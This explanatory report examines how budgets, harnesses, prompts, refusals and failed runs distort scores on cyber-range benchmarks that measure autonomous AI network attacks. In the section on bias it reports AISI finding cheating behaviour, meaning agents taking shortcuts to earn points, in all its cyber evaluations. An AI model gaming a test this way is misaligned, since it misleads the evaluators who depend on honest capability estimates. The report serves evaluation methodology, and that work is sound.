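# Measurement error in AI cyber-range benchmarks: budgets, tools, prompts, refusals and failed runs

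## What a cyber-range score measures and what can distort it

A cyber range is a simulated network of several computers on which people or programs can practise attacks without touching a real system. Security staff have long trained on ranges, and government institutes and university groups have more recently built them to measure how far an artificial intelligence (AI) model can get when attacking a network without human help. They usually report a success rate, and officials act on such figures. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced that two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest range. The country's National Cyber Security Centre then urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

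A success rate of this kind depends on the model's skill, but also on how long the testers let the model work, which tools and instructions they gave it, whether the model or its provider refused the task, and whether the software kept running.

### From entry point to proof

A language model only reads and writes text, so it needs a harness to attack anything. The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is software that gives the model its task, runs the commands it writes, returns the output and manages its memory. The model, harness and tools together are called an agent. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses for programming that testers now also use in cyber ranges.

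A run is one attempt by one agent at one range, from a fresh start. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) begin each run by booting a clean copy of an attacker's computer, connecting it to the target over a private network, and giving the agent a prompt with the target's address and the goal. When the run ends, they save the full record and restore both machines so that no leftover file or password can help the next attempt.

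The agent works in turns, and in each turn the model chooses an action and sees the result. A range attack usually begins at an entry point, a machine that can be reached from outside the network. The agent takes control of this machine, searches it for passwords and routes to other machines, and then uses it as a relay to reach parts of the network that were not visible before. It repeats these steps from each machine it takes over. The run ends when the agent reports that it has finished, when it reaches a limit on turns, hours or money, when the model refuses to continue, or when something breaks.

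Testers then verify whether the agent succeeded. An agent's own claim of success is weak evidence, so they plant something that only a real compromise can reach or change. In Zero Energy, the agent had to recover the stored password hash of an administrator account in the company's research network. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a hidden objective on each vulnerable machine and checks that the agent reached the objectives in order. Each stage that the range can verify in this way is a milestone.

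A cyber range tests much more than the older capture-the-flag puzzle, in which a player breaks into a vulnerable server and returns a secret string hidden there. These puzzles are easy to grade, because a program only has to compare two strings. But in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's move away from such puzzles, Ghanem (2025) points out that they contain little of a real intrusion. Most run only on Linux. At best they involve a handful of machines that can all reach one another, with few false trails and hardly any monitoring. A range has separate network segments and machines that lead nowhere, and what the agent learns in one part of the network may only become useful in another.

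The difference shows in results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the Anthropic model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles. The same model completed the 32-stage attack in 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. AISI thinks this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Jiang and colleagues isolate the effect more cleanly because their milestones lie along a single path. Depending on the model, between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that had taken the first machine failed later.

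### Turning runs into a percentage

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 30% of its runs, but on average it completed 22 of the 32 stages, or 69%. The first figure is an all-or-nothing score, which measures whether the agent can complete an attack, and the second is a milestone score, which gives credit for partial progress. All-or-nothing scores can be useless when agents are weak. In early tests by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, no agent took full control of any of the ten core challenges, so every model would have scored zero. With credit for checkpoints, the best reached 35%.

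Even among milestone scores there is room to choose. Kimi-K3, the strongest model in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, reached the first of three objectives in 73.8% of runs, the second in 64.2% and the third in 55.7%. Their "chain progress" measure, which divides the deepest stage reached by the length of the chain, comes to 64.6% for the same runs. (It has to: it is the mean of the other three.)

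Repeated runs add another choice. Three measures are common:

- Pass@1 is the success rate in a single attempt.
- Pass@3 (Avg.) is the average success rate over three attempts.
- Pass@3 (Max) is the share of tasks that at least one of three attempts solved.

Suppose a range has five target machines, A to E, and an agent makes three runs. It takes A and B in the first run, nothing in the second, and A, C and D in the third. Pass@1, scored on the first run, is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Pass@3 (Avg.) is 5 successes out of 15 chances, or 33%. Pass@3 (Max) includes every machine taken in at least one run, so it is 4 out of 5, or 80%, even though no single run took more than three machines.

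Pass@1 and Pass@3 (Avg.) both estimate the chance that one fresh attempt will take a given target, but the average uses three times as much data. Pass@3 (Max) estimates the score for someone who can try three times and keep every success. It can never fall below the average, and it tends to rise with the number of attempts allowed. The names are easy to confuse because many papers write plain "pass@3" for the Max version. *CyberPersistBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can install themselves on a machine and stay there, is one of them.

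### AgentCyberRange

One public benchmark, *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, Fudan University, June 2026), reports all three measures for the same runs. It has eight ranges with a total of 156 internal hosts (a host is any machine on the network). Each range has between 15 and 23 hosts across three to seven network segments, and only a few machines connect one segment to the next. Of the 156 hosts, 43 lie on an intended attack path, and the other 113 are decoys or ordinary services on which an agent can waste many turns. Some ranges restart machines during the run, so an agent has to keep its access after a restart. Others run antivirus software or include a simulated defender that reacts to noisy behaviour.

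The benchmark also has a web track, with 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. A success in that track means one proven vulnerability, while a success in the ranges means control of a host, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

In the ranges, the prompt tells the agent to write a named file on every host it compromises as proof. A file in the ordinary temporary directory proves that the agent can act as a normal user. If the task requires full control, the file must be in a directory that only the administrator account can write to. The verifier checks these directories at intervals and credits the host once it finds the file.

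Liu and colleagues tested six model-harness pairs, running each three times under the same turn and time limits. At Level-0, the setting with no hints, the agent knows only its entry points. The range-track results below are listed with the best three-run average first, and time and cost are rounded.

| Model | Harness | Pass@3 (Avg.) | Pass@3 (Max) | Pass@1 | Time (min) | Cost (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
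| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 31.71% | 43.90% | 31.71% | 85 | 37.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 15.04% | 21.95% | 12.20% | 92 | 40.0 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | Qwen Code | 13.02% | 19.51% | 19.51% | 90 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 12.20% | 19.51% | 9.76% | 81 | 20.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 11.37% | 19.51% | 17.07% | 111 | 17.8 |
| Kimi-2.6 | Kimi Code | 5.68% | 12.20% | 12.20% | 104 | 18.2 |

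Cost is presumably measured in millions of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 exclude 12 runs in which the model refused to continue.

GPT-5.5 ranks first on all three success measures, but the order below it depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.7 ties for fourth on Pass@1 and ranks second on the other two. GLM-5.1 ranks third on Pass@1 and fifth on the average.

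The paper gives no denominator for its percentages, but every figure under Pass@1 and Pass@3 (Max) is a whole multiple of 1/41, so the score is very likely based on 41 targets. If so, one target more or less changes a single-run score by 2.4 percentage points, and the percentages are less precise than their two decimal places suggest.

### Three quantities a score may estimate

To call a score too high or too low, people first need to say what it is meant to estimate. There are at least three possibilities, and people often confuse them.

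The first is **the most the model can do**. A government institute needs to know this when it asks whether a model has become dangerous. Measuring it takes serious elicitation, meaning effort to get the model's best performance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is an example. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is the right way to read an honest result of this type, because an agent that solves a range has shown that it can, while one that fails may only have needed a better harness or a larger budget.

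The second is **what a product does as sold**, with its refusals and its provider's filters in place. A company choosing an agent to test its own defences needs to know this. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) scores both how often an agent declines the work and how well it finds vulnerabilities, and treats the two together as the agent's practical value to a security team. Zero Energy can't measure this, and AISI warns that its results do not reflect performance when safeguards are active.

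The third is **what an attacker with stated resources would get**. The tester has to fix the attacker's money, time, skill and starting position, and those choices can decide the result. Both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. A limit of $300 per attempt would have eliminated at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes and kept at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's reminder that a real attacker would also have to gain initial access, deal with safeguards, and avoid or outpace any security team watching.

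A model may work for a few turns and then refuse to continue because the task looks like a crime. If the aim is to learn the most the model can do, the refusal is a measurement error, because the run didn't measure the model's skill. If the aim is to describe the product, the refusal is a valid result, and a tester who discards the run will overstate what a customer gets. If the aim is to estimate what a particular attacker could do, the treatment of the refusal depends on the resources stated at the outset, especially whether the attacker can use another model.

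Published benchmarks handle refusals differently, and their papers don't always specify which quantity the score is meant to measure. Liu and colleagues excluded the refused runs, so their figure for Claude Opus 4.7 is closer to the first quantity. Jiang and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, as *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does on its puzzle track, so those scores are closer to the second. Either rule is defensible, but scores computed under different rules should not be compared directly.

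Whether other events count as errors also depends on the quantity being measured. A turn limit that stops a promising attack is an error for the first quantity, but not for the third if the attacker faces the same limit. An overloaded API (the connection through which the harness reaches the model) hides the model's skill, but customers may face the same overload. A range that crashes halfway through a run is an error for any of the quantities.

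### Bias and noise

Errors also differ in whether more runs reduce them. Noise is the random scatter between runs under identical conditions, and its effect on the average shrinks as runs are added. Bias shifts the score in one direction however many runs there are. For example, if the time limit is too short, a hundred runs will give a very stable average that is still too low.

Kimi-2.6's scores in the table above show how noise can make two models look equal in a single run. Kimi-2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 both have a Pass@1 of 12.20%, but Kimi-2.6 averages 5.68% over three runs and Claude averages 15.04%. If there were 41 targets, Kimi-2.6 had five successes in one run and two in the other two runs combined.

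Scores can vary between runs because the same model may choose different approaches. Liu and colleagues describe two attempts by GPT-5.5 at the same vulnerable service. In one, it tried Metasploit, a standard toolkit of ready-made exploits, and failed. In the other, it wrote its own exploit and compromised the host. One such choice early in a run can affect many targets, because an agent that fails to compromise one machine can't reach the hosts behind it. Successes and failures therefore cluster, and 41 targets spread over eight ranges provide much less information than 41 independent trials would.

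Luck can change a score substantially when there are only a few runs. About a month after its first test of Mythos Preview, AISI reported that a newer version had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty runs, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, are better evidence of progress. The earlier version could not complete it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 runs.

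Bias distorts comparisons most when it differs between models. If a short time limit lowered every score by five points, the ranking would stay the same. But if it lowers a slow, careful model's score by ten points and doesn't affect a quick one's, it can change the ranking, and repeating the runs won't reveal this. A confounder is a difference in test conditions that varies along with the model and that a reader can mistake for a difference in skill. The harness column in the table shows many potential confounders, since GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and Qwen-3.7-Max in Qwen Code. To find out how much a condition matters, a tester has to change only that condition. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an international joint testing exercise that did this with prompts and tools on two puzzle benchmarks.

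Some biases make models look stronger than they are, so a score is not always a safe lower bound on capability. AISI said in July 2026 that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and an agent that earns points through a shortcut looks more capable than it is. Zero Energy was also biased upward, because a misconfigured router let models reach protected internal services from the start, without first taking over the outer machines as AISI had intended.

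### What pushes a score up or down

Liu and colleagues write that longer budgets, stronger tools or prompts written for a particular system may raise success rates, and that unstable APIs, safety refusals and execution failures may lower measured performance. (An execution failure is a run spoiled by an outage, a timeout, a crash or a faulty range rather than by the agent's lack of skill.) Their table is therefore a cautious estimate of the most these models could do, with one exception. They computed the rates for models affected by refusals or API trouble from completed runs only, so those events do not lower the rates by being counted as failures.

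They also caution that the verifier, which requires observable evidence, rarely credits a false success but may miss partial progress and valid alternative attack paths. An agent that finds a working password for a host but runs out of turns before using it scores zero for that host, just like an agent that never noticed the host. On the web track, the verifier compares each finding with a reference list. GPT-5.5 discovered a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows, but earned nothing for it in the main score because it was not on the list. This bias also lowers scores, perhaps most for the most inventive agents.

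The table below shows whether each of the five main sources of error usually makes a score overstate or understate the most a model can do. It also gives a case for each in which the opposite happens.

| Source of error | Expected direction | A case where it reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Budget too small for the task | Score too low | For an attacker with little money, a generous budget makes the score too high |
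| Harness or tools weaker than the best available | Score too low | GPT-5.5 failed with the ready-made toolkit and succeeded with an exploit it wrote itself (one pair of runs, so perhaps luck) |
| Prompt not suited to the system, or short on information | Score too low | When Liu and colleagues added a map of the network to the prompt, the three-run average fell for four of the six pairs; for Claude Opus 4.7 it went from 15.04% to 10.56% |
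| Refusals and safeguard blocks (filters run by the provider) counted as failures | Score too low | With refused runs left out, the score is too high if the model refused mostly where it would have failed anyway |
| Execution failures counted as the agent's own | Score too low | The router fault in Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended |

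## Setting the budget of tokens, turns and time

Every run needs a limit, because a stuck agent can keep trying commands for days at the tester's expense. Testers cap tokens, turns, hours or money, often several at once, and record a failure if the agent reaches a cap before the goal. The record doesn't distinguish an agent that could never have succeeded from one that needed another twenty minutes. Statisticians call such data censored, meaning that observation ended too early to show whether the event would have happened.

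Suppose an agent needs 4 million tokens to complete one attack, 9 million for a second and 35 million for a third. Under a cap of 10 million, it scores two out of three, and the score doesn't show whether the third attack was beyond the agent's ability or only needed more tokens. Caps therefore lower scores most on long attacks. In a range, a cap also cuts off the end of long attacks, where the agent would have entered the deepest part of the network.

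Until recently this error was usually small, because a bigger budget mostly added cost and did little to improve results. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, explains that many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their own work, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long stretches.

### The study by AISI and Irregular

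AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the offensive skills of AI models, checked whether this was still true. Each ran a subset of its own private cyber tasks on leading models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50M tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used some form of context compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary, so that a run could continue beyond the model's context limit.

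Success rates kept rising as the token budget grew, and newer models gained more than older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10M to 50M tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists 71 tasks in AISI's puzzle suite. If the 8% figure covers all of them, it represents about six tasks. AISI estimates that recent models can benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times those typical in the field.

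The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% at 2M tokens might reach 30% at 50M. That increase in budget is 4.6 doublings, so the model would gain about 5.4 points per doubling and score between 17% and 18% at 10M.

By the same arithmetic, later points take more tokens. The next 5.4 points would take another 50M tokens per run, and a score of 50% would take about 660M. The rule can't hold at every budget, because it gives a score of zero at about 1M tokens, negative scores below that, and scores above 100% at very large budgets.

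Single runs were cheap. At the 50M limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. At $10 a run, five runs on each of 71 puzzles would cost about $3,550 for one model, and testing more models or settings would raise the total.

AISI lists three limitations. The tasks were all cyber tasks, and results from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, suggest that extra tokens do not help in the same way on some software tasks. AISI also couldn't separate exactly how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the harness, although differences between models in the same type of harness suggest that the model matters. Finally, there were enough runs to show the effect but too few to estimate the true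 success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. The 8% figure seems especially sensitive to the small number of runs, because with only a few attempts per task, a model that rarely succeeds, but usually does so early in a run, can look like one that needs a large budget.

### Task length and token use

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from July 2026, suggests why success might rise so steadily with the budget. For each task that at least one agent had solved, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a skilled human would need. The data cover 211 software tasks from METR, attempted by 20 models, and 78 of AISI's own cyber puzzles, attempted by 11 models.

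The number of tokens a task needs grows as a power of the time it takes a person, with an exponent that AISI estimates at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, and each increase in the budget makes some longer tasks feasible. Because AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task, wasteful runs are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

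The examples in the post don't fit this exponent. AISI writes that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. With an exponent of 1, an hour-long task should take 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not a thousand times as many. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, an hour-long task would take 300,000 and an eight-hour task 2.4M. AISI's results are closer to these lower figures, at least for the newest models. Mythos Preview solves all six of the institute's longest puzzles, each estimated at eight hours or more, with 2.5M tokens. Testers shouldn't base a budget on the post's round numbers.

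The fit also has a selection problem, because it includes only solved tasks and the testers' caps stopped some runs that would have succeeded with a larger budget. Since the missing points probably belong mostly to long tasks, the true exponent could be higher than the fitted one. AISI warns that the scatter around the trend is considerable, that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and that the relationship may change as models improve.

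Extra tokens help much more on some kinds of task than on others. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded by a second model, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10M and gained 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, raising it from 16M to 30M also added 0.3 points, although published tests there already use large budgets. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, going from 1M to 10M added 11.7 points on average. AISI suggests that tokens are most useful where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A cyber range constantly provides this kind of feedback, such as whether a password works.

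### Success curves on The Last Ones

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 at several token budgets. The models attacked The Last Ones, AISI's 32-stage corporate network, and an industrial range. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens and did not level off. Raising the budget from 10M to 100M tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the agent.

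According to the news site The Decoder, the curves for older models such as GPT-4o flatten out early, while those for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber climb steeply past 1M tokens. AISI reports that with up to 100M tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 stages and Mythos Preview completed 22.

No model that AISI tested finished the whole attack with a budget below 30M tokens. With a 10M cap, they would therefore all have scored 0% under all-or-nothing scoring. A milestone score would still have separated the weakest model from the strongest, so partial credit matters more as the cap gets lower.

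The 30M threshold also affects how a tester should divide a fixed token budget. 100M tokens would allow one run of 100M, three of 33M or ten of 10M. Ten short runs would provide the most data on the early stages but, going by AISI's results, no completed attacks. McFadyen and colleagues studied this trade-off on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. When they split each benchmark's full budget into ten short attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the average score rose on all five, by 28 points on HealthBench but by less than 3 on FrontierMath. Some of the newest models scored lower on FrontierMath this way because they made better use of one long run.

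On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving at 100M tokens. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its skill at a low level of performance, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the stages. In May 2026 AISI had expected performance to keep improving beyond 100M tokens, especially for recent models. The plateau for Mythos Preview is weak evidence against that, because each model had only about five runs.

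### Time horizons under a 2.5M cap

AISI also deliberately uses a much lower cap. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports time horizons for AISI's puzzle suite. A time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds with a given probability, here 80%. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

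AISI caps every model at 2.5M tokens per task in this measurement. It says that the cap understates what the models can do, but that it makes results comparable over time. Without the cap, the newest models fail too rarely for AISI to calculate a horizon.

Even with the cap, the newest models have reached the ceiling of the suite. Its longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. Estimating a horizon requires finding the task length at which a model begins to fail, and these two models hardly fail. Like a tight budget, the lack of longer tasks makes the score understate what the models can do. Longer tasks might correct this error, but more tokens won't.

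In July AISI estimated the horizons again with 50M tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the best models' horizons rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is longer than the longest task AISI listed in May, so it is probably an extrapolation. Both gains are smaller than the power law alone would suggest. If the length of the tasks a model could complete grew in proportion to its budget, 20 times the tokens would make the horizon 20 times as long, but AISI found it was only six or seven times as long. Longer tasks presumably require something besides more tokens.

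The token cap also affects the measured rate of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50M tokens than at 2.5M. In *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, The Decoder gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower one. The token budget is not the only difference between the 40 to 50 day estimate and AISI's better-known estimate of 4.7 months, which AISI made in February 2026 from models going back to late 2024, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

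### Equal turns are not equal budgets

Many benchmarks limit turns instead of tokens because turns are easy to count and look fair. In AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues gave each agent 500 turns and two hours in the ranges, and 150 turns and two hours on the web track. But one turn can be a short command or a long piece of reasoning followed by a script, and a turn takes much longer if the model's API is slow. Average use per run in the ranges varied from 17.8M to 40.0M tokens and from 81 to 111 minutes.

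The next table gives these figures for each model, assuming the paper's cost column counts tokens. It also includes two calculations, the number of tokens per minute and an estimate, based on the web track, of how long 500 turns would take. GLM-5.1, for instance, averaged 74.5 minutes on the web track with at most 150 turns, so each turn took at least 29.8 seconds on average. At that pace, 500 turns would take at least 248 minutes.

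| Model | Tokens per run (M) | Minutes per run | Tokens per minute | Least time for 500 turns at web-track pace (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.4 | 85 | 440,000 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0 | 92 | 436,000 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.0 | 81 | 248,000 | 151 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 21.8 | 90 | 242,000 | 127 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.2 | 104 | 175,000 | 163 |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.8 | 111 | 160,000 | 248 |

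Every model had the same limit of 500 turns, but for some the two-hour time limit was probably the tighter one. At the pace they kept on the web track, four of the six models could not have used 500 turns in two hours, and GLM-5.1 could have used at most 242. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also had the two best three-run averages, may have had time for all 500.

This evidence is indirect, because turns in a range may be faster or slower than turns against a web application, and different harnesses may count a turn differently. A low figure is also not always a sign of a limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged only 81 minutes, so many of its runs probably ended because the agent thought it had finished, which the rules allowed. GLM-5.1 is more worrying, because its average run ended less than nine minutes before the timeout.

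The benchmark's software records why each run ended, and it distinguishes a timeout from an exhausted turn limit. But the results tables give only averages, so they don't show how many runs each limit stopped. McFadyen and colleagues publish such a breakdown for their own benchmarks, which shows where a larger budget is most likely to matter. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the token budget ended 34.5% of the runs in which the model got no feedback on its answers, compared with 5.8% on FrontierMath.

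Time limits are especially hard to reproduce. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of agents that operate a computer's desktop, warns that its times reflect the state of the providers' APIs on the day of testing, and that providers control any later changes. The same model could miss a target on a cyber range only because its provider was busy. If the benchmark isn't meant to measure speed, a token cap is safer, with a time limit long enough that few runs reach it.

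Token counts need a definition too. The harness usually resends the history to the model at each turn, so an agent with a history of 80,000 tokens would use 40M in 500 turns even if it wrote very little. Providers often cache this repeated text and charge less for it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) includes cached text in its budget of 100M tokens and argues that this makes little difference to the shape of a long run, because the model's context window limits how much history it can carry. That argument works within one agent, but the same cap can still allow two agents very different amounts of new work if one carries a much longer history.

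Agents can also leave part of a budget unused by stopping too soon. *When Agents Slow Down* deals with this by repeatedly reopening the session where the agent left it until it reaches the target. A tester measuring the most a model can do should consider the same rule. It would be wrong for a product test, because deciding when to stop is part of what the customer gets.

### Reasoning effort as a hidden budget

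Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and providers offer a setting for its length, usually called reasoning effort. This setting acts as a budget within each turn, which readers can't see if a report gives only the turn limit.

An agent might write 500 tokens of commands per turn, plus 2,000 tokens of reasoning at low effort or 16,000 at high effort. Over 500 turns, that comes to 1.25M tokens at low effort and 8.25M at high effort. A turn limit therefore lets the agent use far more tokens at high effort, and this advantage is easy to miss. Under a time limit, high effort can be a handicap. At 100 tokens per second, and ignoring the time the commands take, two hours are enough for 288 low-effort turns but only 43 high-effort ones.

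So the direction of the error depends on which limit ends the run. Setting every model to "high" doesn't remove the problem, because each provider decides what its labels mean. McFadyen and colleagues ran Anthropic's models at a setting called xhigh and OpenAI's at high, with at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, and counted those tokens toward the total budget. They chose 16,000 because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, reportedly peaks there. It is unclear whether that is also the best value for an attack lasting hundreds of turns.

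### How a cap can reverse a ranking

Models gain from extra tokens at different rates, so ranking them at a single budget can give the wrong order. Suppose model A scores 20% and model B scores 10% at 2M tokens, and each doubling of the budget adds 2 points for A and 6 for B. After *d* doublings the scores are 20 + 2*d* and 10 + 6*d*, which are equal when *d* is 2.5. The models therefore tie at 25% with a budget of 2M × 2^2.5, or about 11M tokens.

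Two testers could both measure correctly and still rank A and B differently because they set different caps. A tester with a cap of 2M tokens would report that A is twice as good as B. One with a cap of 64M, five doublings higher, would find that A scores 30% and B scores 40%.

On AISI's puzzles, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more points per tenfold increase in tokens. The rank correlation between release date and this gain was 0.94, where 1 would mean a perfect match. A low token cap therefore tends to favour older models and make progress look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range.

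Matching two models' budgets also requires choosing a unit. METR (2026) treats a model's score as a function of expenditure, which can be money, tokens or time. If B's tokens cost twice as much as A's, B gets half as many for the same money. The models' scores then cross at 28%, when A has 32M tokens and B has 16M. Money is usually the fairest unit for a given attacker or customer, but price changes can make a comparison in dollars out of date even if the models stay the same.

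### Choosing a budget

A tester can draw a success curve without separate experiments at 2M, 10M and 50M tokens by running every attempt to the highest affordable cap and recording the token count at which the agent reaches each milestone. The score at a lower budget is the share of runs that had succeeded by that point. McFadyen and colleagues build their curves this way, with tokens on a logarithmic axis. The method assumes that the agent would have behaved the same under the lower cap, which may not hold if the prompt includes its remaining budget.

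The next step is to check whether the curve is still rising at the token cap. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the cap from the score at the full cap, then divide by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak if this gain is below 1 percentage point. All ten models tested on AISI's puzzles exceeded this threshold at 50M tokens, so even that budget was too small to show their full ability.

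A few extra successes are enough to exceed the threshold. Five runs on each of 71 puzzles make 355 attempts, so one extra success in the last doubling of the budget comes to 0.9 points per tenfold increase, and two count as growth. On The Last Ones, five runs have 160 stages between them, and one extra stage comes to 2.1 points, so a plateau means that no run completed another stage between 50M and 100M tokens. With few runs this could easily be luck, so a tester should also check how the failed runs ended. If most were still working when the cap stopped them, a flat curve is poor evidence of a plateau. The curve may also be flat because a turn limit or timeout ended the runs.

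Irregular has proposed a second guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high with a very small budget, because few attempts succeed, and with a very large one, because most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that finding the budget between these extremes that gives the lowest cost per success can "maximise capability estimation without overspending".

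AISI's earlier example shows why this advice needs care. If every run spends its whole budget, the model that scores 5% at 2M tokens uses 40M tokens per success. At a budget of 10M it uses 57M per success, and at 50M, where it scores 30%, it uses 167M. Tokens per success are lowest at a budget of about 2.9M, where just under 8% of runs succeed. A tester who stopped there would miss most of what the model can do. The advice works better for a single long task like The Last Ones, where no model succeeds below 30M tokens, so the budget that minimises tokens per success must be higher.

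Cost per success is therefore a good measure of what an attack would cost someone, and a poor way to find the most a model can do. It can also expose spending that achieves nothing. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, gave four agents the same ten tasks, which were to find and trigger flaws in real software, with two hours for each. GPT-5.5 in Codex solved eight for $21.43, or $2.68 per success. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved all ten in one harness for $8.58, or $0.86 each. In another harness it solved five for $49.34, or $9.87 each. (They ran each task only once, so the exact figures are rough.)

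Published results should state the budget the tester chose. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the benchmarks they studied, including papers, leaderboards and developers' reports, and found that 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no turn limit. Irregular's more recent *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also gives no limit of any kind. It reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved only 34, and that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were much cheaper at equal token prices. If there was a cap, it may have stopped more of the older model's attempts, but readers can't tell how much of the gap this explains.

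A low fixed cap is sometimes the right choice. A test of what an attacker could do with $20 should stop at $20, and a company that will give its agent one hour per night should test it with one hour. A low cap also suits a long-running series like AISI's time horizons, where old and new models have to face the same conditions and AISI can't keep paying for 50M-token runs of every model it has tested. It still helps to run a few models with the large budget too, because the growth rate measured in such a series applies only to the cap it used.

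## Choosing the harness and the attack tools

The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's results. In tests by Lu and Chen, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved ten tasks in OpenCode, a general programming tool, but only five in the harness that came with Cybench, a set of security puzzles. Its runs took 12 minutes on average in OpenCode and 81 in the Cybench harness. The model also solved five tasks in EnIGMA, a harness designed for security work. Lu and Chen had checked that the same analysis programs were available in every harness, so missing tools don't explain the difference.

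A tester therefore has to choose and report the harness and the attack tools separately. The harness determines how the model acts and what stays in its history. The attack tools are the programs on the machine the agent works from, along with any instructions for using them.

### What a harness does

To run a tool, the harness must first find an action in the model's output. Cybench's harness looks for a field labelled "Command:". OpenCode requires arguments in a fixed form and rejects a malformed call before running it. In the harness that Al-Kaswan and colleagues used, the model writes short Python programs, which can combine several commands in one turn. A model with little training on one of these formats may waste turns on rejected calls, which lowers its score for a reason unrelated to its skill at attacking networks.

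Command output can also be very long. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a run whose history grew to 54,000 tokens over 108 commands. One command returned more than 30,000 characters, mostly file paths. A harness can pass all of the output to the model, cut it at a fixed length, or save it to a file and show only the beginning. Passing everything makes the useful facts hard to find, while cutting the output may remove the only line that contains a password.

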